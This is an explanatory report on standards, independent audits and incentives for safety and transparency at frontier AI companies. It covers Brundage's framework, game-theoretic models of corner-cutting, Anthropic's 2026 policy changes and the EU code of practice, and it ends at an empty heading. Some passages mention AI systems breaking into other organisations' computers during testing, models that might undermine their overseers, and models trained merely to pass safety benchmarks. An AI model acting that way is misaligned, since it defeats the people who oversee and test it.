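# Standards, audits and incentives for transparency and safety at AI companies

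## What would such a framework consist of?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. People who buy, insure, regulate or live alongside these models have few ways to find out how safe they are. Since about 2019, researchers, governments and some developers have proposed various combinations of shared safety standards, independent audits, disclosure requirements, and rewards for companies that do well. These proposals aim to make companies benefit from being safe and from letting others check.

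*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments of AI rely on public documents and publicly available products. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give outsiders more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence what the outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. Developers also have products to sell, and the paper describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch isn't delayed. This can happen without outright dishonesty, because close-knit teams can easily talk themselves out of their doubts.

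Even people inside an AI company may not know whether it keeps its safety promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives senior managers, board members and employees on other teams as examples.

In other industries, independent specialists examine confidential material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company books. The same approach suits AI, where publishing everything would help little because some details are trade secrets, some would help an attacker get around the safeguards, and much of the rest makes sense only to experts. This arrangement is still new in AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists the obstacles that auditors meet: companies worry about exposing commercial secrets, may not know what an auditor needs, and may never have kept the relevant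 records in usable order.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, says in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that a working system needs three parts: standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do.

He uses "standard" to mean a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. Food regulators set limits on contaminants, and aviation regulators specify how a manufacturer must test an aeroplane, but frontier AI has little that is as settled. His definition covers more than the formal technical standards issued by standards organisations, partly because some requirements may be hard to state that precisely, and partly because a technical standard can be paywalled and read by hardly anyone.

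For incentives, Brundage would like the US Congress to set fines for developers that violate specific standards, while encouraging companies to report their mistakes honestly. He would add pressure from insurers that charge careful companies less, investors that ask about safety before lending, and government departments and firms that buy only from developers meeting a standard. He wants several of these at once because a company that doesn't mind its insurance premium may still fear a lawsuit, and an industry will find it harder to capture five sources of pressure than one.

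On his account, evidence can reach outsiders in three ways: a company can publish it, an independent assessor can examine what the company cannot publish, and employees can come forward when the official story is false, if the law or company policy protects them. Strong whistleblower protection also makes the absence of reports informative. If staff could safely report a flagrant violation and nobody has, there is somewhat less reason to suspect one.

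All three parts are necessary. Suppose, for example, that a company announces its new model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

Without a standard, an audit's results are hard to interpret or compare. An auditor might confirm that a model refused 98 of every 100 requests for working attack code, but nobody would have specified what rate is good enough. An attacker can ask again, and if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A rival could truthfully announce a similar rate after trying only a dozen politely worded requests, so a buyer could learn almost nothing by comparing the two.

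Even with a standard and an audit, a company that has no incentive to comply can release a model that failed. Suppose the standard requires the model to withstand skilled testers for forty hours, and the auditor reports that it failed after three. Fixing it would take two months, and a competitor launches next week. If the company faces no fine and is unlikely to lose customers, it can release the model on schedule.

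Finally, if the framework keeps the standard and the fine but drops the evidence, the company that did the forty hours of testing and the company that skipped them publish the same sentence. Companies are then fined only after an attack has exposed the weakness, and until that happens, a company that looks hard for faults is only collecting proof against itself.

Brundage says society needs more than these three parts, including technical safeguards that work, some resilience to the accidents and misuse that get through, a way of knowing who the leading developers are, and channels for sharing news of incidents. But the three parts are useful for assessing any particular law or pledge. In the European Union's AI Act, for instance, he identifies fines tied to company income as the incentive and a code of practice that details the Act's requirements as the standards. He notes that people are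 still debating how much of the evidence should come from third parties.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of this talk of auditing is premature. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and is concerned with loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its overseers, and when a model does well on a benchmark of good behaviour, outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught it to pass. In her view, the field most needs many more concrete, published findings, both from the companies and from outside investigators who work as scientists do, by framing hypotheses, looking for evidence in inventive ways, and sharing it publicly.

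Brundage and colleagues accept part of the premise. They say verifying a trivial claim has little value, so they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards and informal best practice as well as the companies' own statements. This helps where some best practice exists. For cyberattacks, experts can at least write a test and see whether a model passes. They mostly can't do this yet for loss of control, where the possible harm is greatest, so Cotra's objection is strongest there. But she objects to the order of the work rather than to any of the three parts, and she too expects the industry to need shared technical standards, uniformly enforced.

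### Who checks what

Discussions of AI safety standards often refer to two kinds of company document, safety frameworks and model cards. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, typically catastrophic ones such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, staff usually assess first how dangerous a model's capabilities are, then whether the safeguards around it are good enough. A model card, which many companies now call a system card, describes what a particular release can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. The card should give readers some evidence of how the company followed its framework for that model.

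An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the invented case, it is the attempt to get attack code out of the model. The developer's own staff run evaluations, as do outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who check whether the company's tests support its conclusions from outsiders who use their own methods, a distinction that matters because a company can carry out a badly chosen test without error.

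In this report, an audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims and practices, not just its models, against a standard, using non-public information such as internal reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The word is generally used more loosely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as an objective process for determining how far an object meets specified requirements, and allows a company to audit itself. It calls an assessment first-party when the company itself does it, second-party when a customer or someone else with a user's interest does it, and third-party when the assessor is independent and has no such interest. An assessment by a consultant whom the company hires and controls still counts as first-party.

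Auditors can assess whether a company complies with its safety framework or whether the framework is adequate. In a compliance audit, they check whether the company did what its framework promised. Homewood and colleagues, who prefer the word "review" for voluntary checks of this sort, consider several kinds of reviewer, including the Big Four accounting firms, law firms, security auditors and specialist evaluators. They suggest that a reasonably ambitious company might have an accounting firm and an evaluation firm conduct a review together every twelve months. In an adequacy assessment, outsiders judge whether the framework and the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose a framework promises one afternoon of cyberattack testing by two employees, and the company carries it out. The company would pass a compliance audit but would be much less likely to pass an adequacy assessment. An accounting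 firm would struggle to conduct that assessment without people who understand how attackers work.

ISO/IEC define certification as a third party's statement that something meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in doing a particular kind of assessment. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO and the IEC, two Geneva-based bodies, wrote the standard. Schellman, a private firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, examined Anthropic and issued the certificate. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredits certifiers.

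Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that such a certificate confirms a process for identifying and managing AI risks but does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude, Anthropic's model. A company could hold one and still sell a model that writes attack code on request. The UK government also warns that certifying methods of AI assessment while experts still disagree about them may suggest a consensus that does not exist.

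### Open-weight and closed models

The value of a check also depends on how the developer releases the model. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can access the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

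What the company's cyberattack claim covers depends on whether it has published the model's weights. The company can watch for misuse of a closed model, strengthen a refusal that turns out to be weak, or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to copies of a model whose weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove, so a refusal that an auditor confirmed may be missing from an altered copy within days. Publishing the weights does make one part of the scheme easier, since researchers can test the model without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing proposal for closed models and say that only some of it applies to open-weight ones.

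### Where the idea came from

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early statement of the approach, treated underinvestment in safety as a collective action problem among competing companies. Its four suggested strategies included opening AI development to more oversight and giving companies stronger incentives to meet safety standards.

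In 2023, companies made the first widely shared promises, a set of eight voluntary commitments to the American government. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covered internal and external red-teaming (testing that tries to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, publishing reports on new models, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the company's best at the time. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

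The list covers the three parts unevenly. It is strongest on evidence, with its model reports and outside testers. Its main provision on standards is a promise to join a forum that would develop some. It sets no penalties for breaking commitments and assigns no outside body to check whether companies kept them. In the same year, Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed regulatory markets, in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them.

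The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, placed legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. American states began making voluntary practices mandatory in 2025, when California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind the California law. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but regulating too late may leave people exposed. The law therefore leaves much of the standard to companies, which design their own risk management, and is strictest about evidence, which companies must disclose and public bodies have the power to check.

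In 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into other organisations' computers during testing, according to Taylor (2026) in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Taylor argues that the capacity to check AI is falling behind what AI can do. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, and OpenAI was backing a proposed FRONTIER Act, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

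## Why would competing companies neglect safety and transparency without one?

By autumn 2026, leaders of rival AI companies were asking for rules that would bind their own firms, even though any of them could already choose to test its models for longer or publish more. Askell and colleagues had offered an explanation seven years earlier: each company may prefer an industry in which everyone is careful, but still lose out by being careful alone.

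Developing AI carefully takes money and time. A company has to check its data, run more tests, sometimes do new research, and occasionally give up a lucrative product. The delay hurts most if being first brings lasting advantages, such as customers who find it inconvenient to switch, or early access to scarce chips and researchers. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, their competitive positions stay roughly the same, but their products are riskier.

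### A game between two companies

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each must decide whether to invest in safety or cut corners without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented profits for each combination of choices, in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B invests in safety | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests in safety** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
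| **A cuts corners** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose between investing in safety and transparency and cutting corners. If B invests, A earns 10 by investing too and 13 by cutting corners and launching first. If B cuts corners, A earns 6 by investing and 8 by cutting corners too. A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had invested.

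Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in this table. Cooperation is more likely if we raise the 10 that each company earns when both are careful ("shared upside"), raise the 6 that a company earns when only it is careful ("low exposure"), lower the 13 that a company earns when only it is careless ("low advantage"), or lower the 8 that each earns when both are careless ("shared downside"). The fifth factor is trust, the probability *p* that A assigns to B's being careful. A should be careful if 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) is greater than 13*p* + 8(1 − *p*).

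With these payoffs, A never does best by investing in safety. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A does better by cutting corners, so goodwill between the two chief executives changes nothing. Trust starts to matter only when the gain from cutting corners is small enough. If customers punished a company that cut corners alone, so that it earned 9 instead of 13, A should invest whenever it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

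Real companies release one model after another, which makes cooperation more likely. Suppose each would respond to a rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners in every later round. A company that cheats then gains 3 in one round and loses 2 in each round after that, so cheating is unprofitable if the company values each round's profit more than 60% as much as the previous round's. But the threat of punishment won't deter A if nobody outside A can tell whether it did its testing, and B may cut corners merely because it suspects A. Brundage thinks such suspicion is already causing some corner-cutting. Askell and colleagues add that if a sudden advance in AI put one company years ahead, there might be no later round in which to punish anyone.

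A reward *b* for passing an independent audit, such as a government contract or a cheaper insurance policy, changes these payoffs. Suppose a careful company always passes and a company that cuts corners passes with probability *q*. When B is careful, A earns 10 + *b* by investing and can expect 13 + *qb* by cutting corners, so investing is better if *b*(1 − *q*) is greater than 3. When B cuts corners, A earns 6 + *b* by investing and can expect 8 + *qb* by cutting corners, so investing is better if *b*(1 − *q*) is greater than 2. Investing in safety is therefore the dominant strategy when *b*(1 − *q*) exceeds 3.

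If the auditor passes 40% of corner-cutters, the reward must exceed 5. If the auditor caught all of them, a reward just above 3 would be enough, but if the auditor missed nine in ten, the reward would have to exceed 30. No reward is big enough if the auditor passes everybody, and even a perfect audit doesn't change anyone's behaviour if no reward depends on it. The reward and the quality of the audit have to be designed together, especially as a large reward gives a corner-cutter more reason to game the audit.

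Auditors will sometimes fail a careful company by mistake. If a careful company passes only 90% of the time and a corner-cutter passes 40%, the condition becomes *b*(0.9 − 0.4) > 3, so the reward must exceed 6. A middling incentive may also produce one careful company and one that takes advantage of it, because each company does best by doing the opposite of the other when *b*(1 − *q*) lies between 2 and 3.

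### How far to believe the game

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. They assume companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, to see how bad things could get. In practice, companies can be more or less careful, they may cut corners without realising it, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to say who has broken it. Arriving first may also not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

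Companies in other industries race each other without abandoning safety. Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which already make failures expensive enough in those industries to keep competition from pushing safety below a certain level. AI companies face the same kinds of pressure, but Askell and colleagues thought it was weaker, and said in 2019 that there was little regulation aimed at AI.

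They propose four strategies. Companies and others can correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a rival doesn't care about safety when it does. Companies can work together on shared research problems, for example by building common datasets for safety research. They can open more of their work to oversight, preferably in small, reciprocal steps so that no company risks much at once. Governments, customers or the industry itself can add rewards and penalties. Better information alone would not help the two companies in the table, because both already know the payoffs and would act differently only if those changed.

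Companies can agree on a minimum of testing and still compete over whose model is better. Competition law complicates such agreements with good reason, since a price war is also a collective action problem among companies, and customers benefit from it.

### Why silence can pay

The game explains why a company might skimp on safety. It doesn't yet explain why a careful company would hide how careful it is.

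*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets, such as the one for used cars, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a business would pay $100 a month for a well-safeguarded AI model and $60 for a careless one, and that the two cost $85 and $50 to supply. If the business can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will offer $80. The careful company now loses $5 a month on every customer, so it can leave the market or, more plausibly for an AI company, stop paying for the safeguards. Buyers come to expect the worse product and pay $60. This process, which economists call adverse selection, prevents a sale that would have left both sides better off, even though nobody has lied.

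The careful company could escape this problem by proving its quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, argued that this can force the other companies to disclose their quality too. Imagine five companies whose models deserve safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and buyers who pay a premium equal to the score they expect. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 60. The best company gains by proving that it deserves 100. Buyers then expect an average of 50 from the other four, so the company with 80 discloses its score too. That lowers the average of the rest to 40, which gives the company with 60 a reason to disclose, and then the company with 40. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from that. If this worked for AI, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

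The argument depends on proof being cheap, and for AI it isn't. Suppose proving a score costs 25. The two best companies still prove theirs. The company with a score of 60 would be left with 35 after paying for proof. It does better by offering no proof, because buyers expect an average of 40 from the bottom three companies. Buyers then can't tell this respectable company from the worst one.

Buyers can treat a company's silence as a bad sign only if it also has no innocent explanation. An AI company can say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and sometimes it will be right. Buyers who can't tell when this is true can't safely assume the worst, so a company with something to hide can give the same excuse.

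Grossman and Milgrom also assume that companies know their own quality, but an AI company may have no clear safety result to reveal. When Anthropic (2026) explained a change of policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

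Even a known score is useless to a buyer who can't interpret it. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate for safety themselves. If customers don't know whether a score of 80 is good, a company that would score 100 gains little by publishing its result, so the chain of disclosures never starts.

Auditors could ease all of these difficulties, partly by spreading the cost of developing tests over many companies, but they can do much less about harm to people who aren't customers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, and Askell and colleagues point out that such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. AI has the same problem on a larger scale. A bank will pay for safeguards that protect the bank, but has less reason to pay for one that stops a stranger from using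 the same model to make a pathogen. Even if companies disclosed every risk, prices would not reflect most of this harm without fines, lawsuits or other outside pressure, and a lawsuit cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is the best available test of the collective action argument, though an imperfect one. In September 2023 the company published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised that if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, it would have matching safeguards ready or would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the policy always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version was looser and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same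 threshold without equivalent ones.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

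Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest grade of protection against the theft of model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

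Anthropic replaced the old promise with several that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. None of these promises covers a close race against careless rivals, when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

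In the game's terms, this is a company offering to invest if it can see the other investing. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about its rivals but admits it will often lack that information. Independent audits of the whole industry could provide some of it.

Anthropic did roughly what the theory predicts, and gave the theory as its reason. This confirms the theory less than it seems to, because Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast, and because a company that merely wanted to escape a burdensome promise would have given the same explanation. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and stress that it did not lower any existing safeguard. On balance, they think it is better to retreat honestly than to maintain a promise that nobody would keep.

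They also relay an argument for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The company now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But it still sets those goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

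Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety promises as worthless. If those promises are worthless, each company has less reason to expect restraint from the others.

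The sharpest public criticism of Anthropic came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened" its pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that suits itself. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories. They include Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, and, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), some accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

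"Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic announced the February change on its website and explained it at length. The complaint about branding is harder to answer. A reputation for safety is a reward, and in Anthropic's case possibly a very large one. If a company can earn it without passing a reliable check, *q* is close to 1, and even an enormous reward gives the company little reason to be careful. Anthropic's reputation is therefore poor evidence of whether the company is careful.

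### Do companies already gain by being safe?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people underestimate how much new recruits can influence other AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and the media, and calls the whole process a "race to the top".

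Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and other companies followed. Anthropic also says that in May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and that some competitors have built similar filters. Askell and colleagues would expect some of this, because buyers who can recognise an unsafe product pay less for it, accidents damage reputations, injured people sue, and many employees care what they are building.

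But the practices that spread required fairly little of companies, and a framework is easy for outsiders to see. Their spread is weak evidence that a rival would copy a delay of several months. The story about recruits is also Amodei's account of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by staying in front, also pushes its rivals to go faster, which is not worth it if its best practices are still inadequate. Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom "very real" and rejects the view that legal liability is enough to ensure safety.

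The proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, give a rough idea of how far one company will go by itself. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic committed on its own to one of the essay's three proposed steps, giving outside evaluators continuing access. Limits on the rate of progress would need coordination between companies, with government support. In a second essay, Amodei added that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The legal minimum he proposes is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), so Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what he would accept if every company had to do it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026)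 finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

Fourteen days is still more than the zero that the two-company game predicts. Parekh also reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Perhaps Anthropic loses little by waiting because it is ahead, or perhaps its managers care about more than profit.

On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Shareholders may test that promise. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that worries about the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The week of the listing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the competition between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

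Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, as one would expect from the game if companies want restraint but would lose too much by adopting it alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he doesn't think its chief executive should set the pace for everybody else.

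## What should the standards require, and who should write them?

Karpf's objection to one chief executive setting the pace for an industry also applies to a company deciding alone what counts as safe enough. Someone has to write the standards, and standards can require quite different things.

### Process, performance and outcome

A process standard specifies how a company must work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company must run a system for finding and handling AI risks. A performance standard sets a test and a pass mark, such as a hypothetical rule that a model must withstand skilled testers for forty hours. An outcome standard limits harm, for instance by requiring a developer to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand.

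Process standards are the easiest to check, but a company can follow every required procedure and still release a dangerous model. Performance standards give results that outsiders can compare. However, a developer can train a model to pass a known test, and a test that challenges this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

Outcome standards deal directly with what people worry about, but they are very hard to verify. A regulator would need about 3,000 catastrophe-free years of operation to confirm the one-in-a-thousand limit with 95% confidence from experience alone, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Assessors therefore have to estimate the risk from test results and the company's procedures, so in practice an outcome standard depends on the other two kinds.

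### Four kinds of author

The table gives a rough comparison of the candidates.

| Author | Speed | Legitimacy | Detail | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Weeks or months | Low, since no outsider has agreed to the rules | As high as the company likes | Very high: the company can rewrite its own rules |
| An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Months | Low to moderate | Potentially high, because members can share unpublished experience | High, especially if smaller rivals have no seat |
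| A formal standards body, such as ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC | Years | Fairly high, through consensus across countries | High on management and terminology, lower on frontier risks | Moderate: large companies can spare more staff for committees |
| A government, or experts it appoints | Months for guidance, often years for law | Highest, if elected politicians can overrule the authors | Anything from general advice to exact deadlines | Moderate: officials rely on companies for information |

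Companies update their own safety frameworks quickly. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, compared eight developers with the European code in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), it found five published frameworks, all versions less than eight months old. But a company can weaken a framework as quickly as it can improve one. Nine months after issuing the version in that comparison, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Companies can also leave out whatever they like. At least two of the five frameworks did not mention any internal or external audit, according to the institute's companion table, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the three Chinese developers in the comparison, had no public framework.

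An industry body can pool what several companies know, but it has little power over a member that ignores its standards. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends adding a public supervisor, an arrangement that already exists in two American industries. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an industry-led body that works to prevent blackouts answers to the federal energy regulator. The paper also recommends that the competition authorities confirm that companies may cooperate on safety if they share nothing about prices or business plans. The authorities gave similar reassurance about cyberthreats in 2014.

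Formal standards bodies have broader support but can take years. ISO and the IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42, which has published more than 20 standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Under the AI Act, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In 2023, the European Commission requested these standards by April 2025. In November 2025, with the work unfinished, it proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other supports were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. The final amendment moved the main deadline by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Frontier models have separate duties,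 but the delay suggests that a frontier law could also be held up if it depended on a committee finishing its standards first.

Governments can produce guidance faster. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process standard. It sorts a company's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, but sets no threshold that the company must meet. It is general enough to be useful to a hospital or a bank, but it gives a frontier developer no criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The European Union has tried to be more specific.

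### The European code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act gives little detail about how. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill the gap. They spent nine months on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), taking comments from companies, civil society and other specialists.

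A company that signs the chapter must examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the company describes how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity. It then compares the model with risk tiers it has already defined. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the tiers improve on common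 practice because a company must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it has a finished model ready to release.

But the company still chooses the limit. The code's central requirement is an outcome standard, yet the code sets no maximum probability of disaster. The company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Two companies could choose very different limits and both claim to comply, at least until the Office objects.

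Other parts of the code are much more exact. Companies must design their security to stop attackers that include a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one attack. A security firm could test a company against that description, so the requirement is close to a performance standard. The code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and found no one qualified.

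To allow for new methods, the code often requires companies to match the "state of the art". It defines best practice as whatever developers of the models it covers accept as best, and the state of the art as the leading work beyond that. The requirement can rise without anyone amending the text, and a company may use a different method if it achieves equal or better safety. This approach works well for cyberattacks, where testers can show that one method finds more weaknesses than another. But if Cotra is right, a company can match the state of the art in measuring the risk of loss of control and still measure it poorly.

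The experts who led the drafting set out their own concerns in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to narrow the scope, review the chapter regularly (perhaps every two years), and allow emergency updates in rare cases.

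### What a signatory gains

By September 2026, the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had announced before the first list came out that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed either.

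Signatories to the code get a more predictable regulator and less paperwork. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the code, while other companies must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the text.

This falls short of a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's duties, so signing mostly affects how it demonstrates compliance. That probably helps explain why so many rivals signed. In the two-company game, a careful company loses because its rival can cut corners, but here the law already binds both companies, and signing adds fairly little to the cost.

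### Enforcement since August 2026

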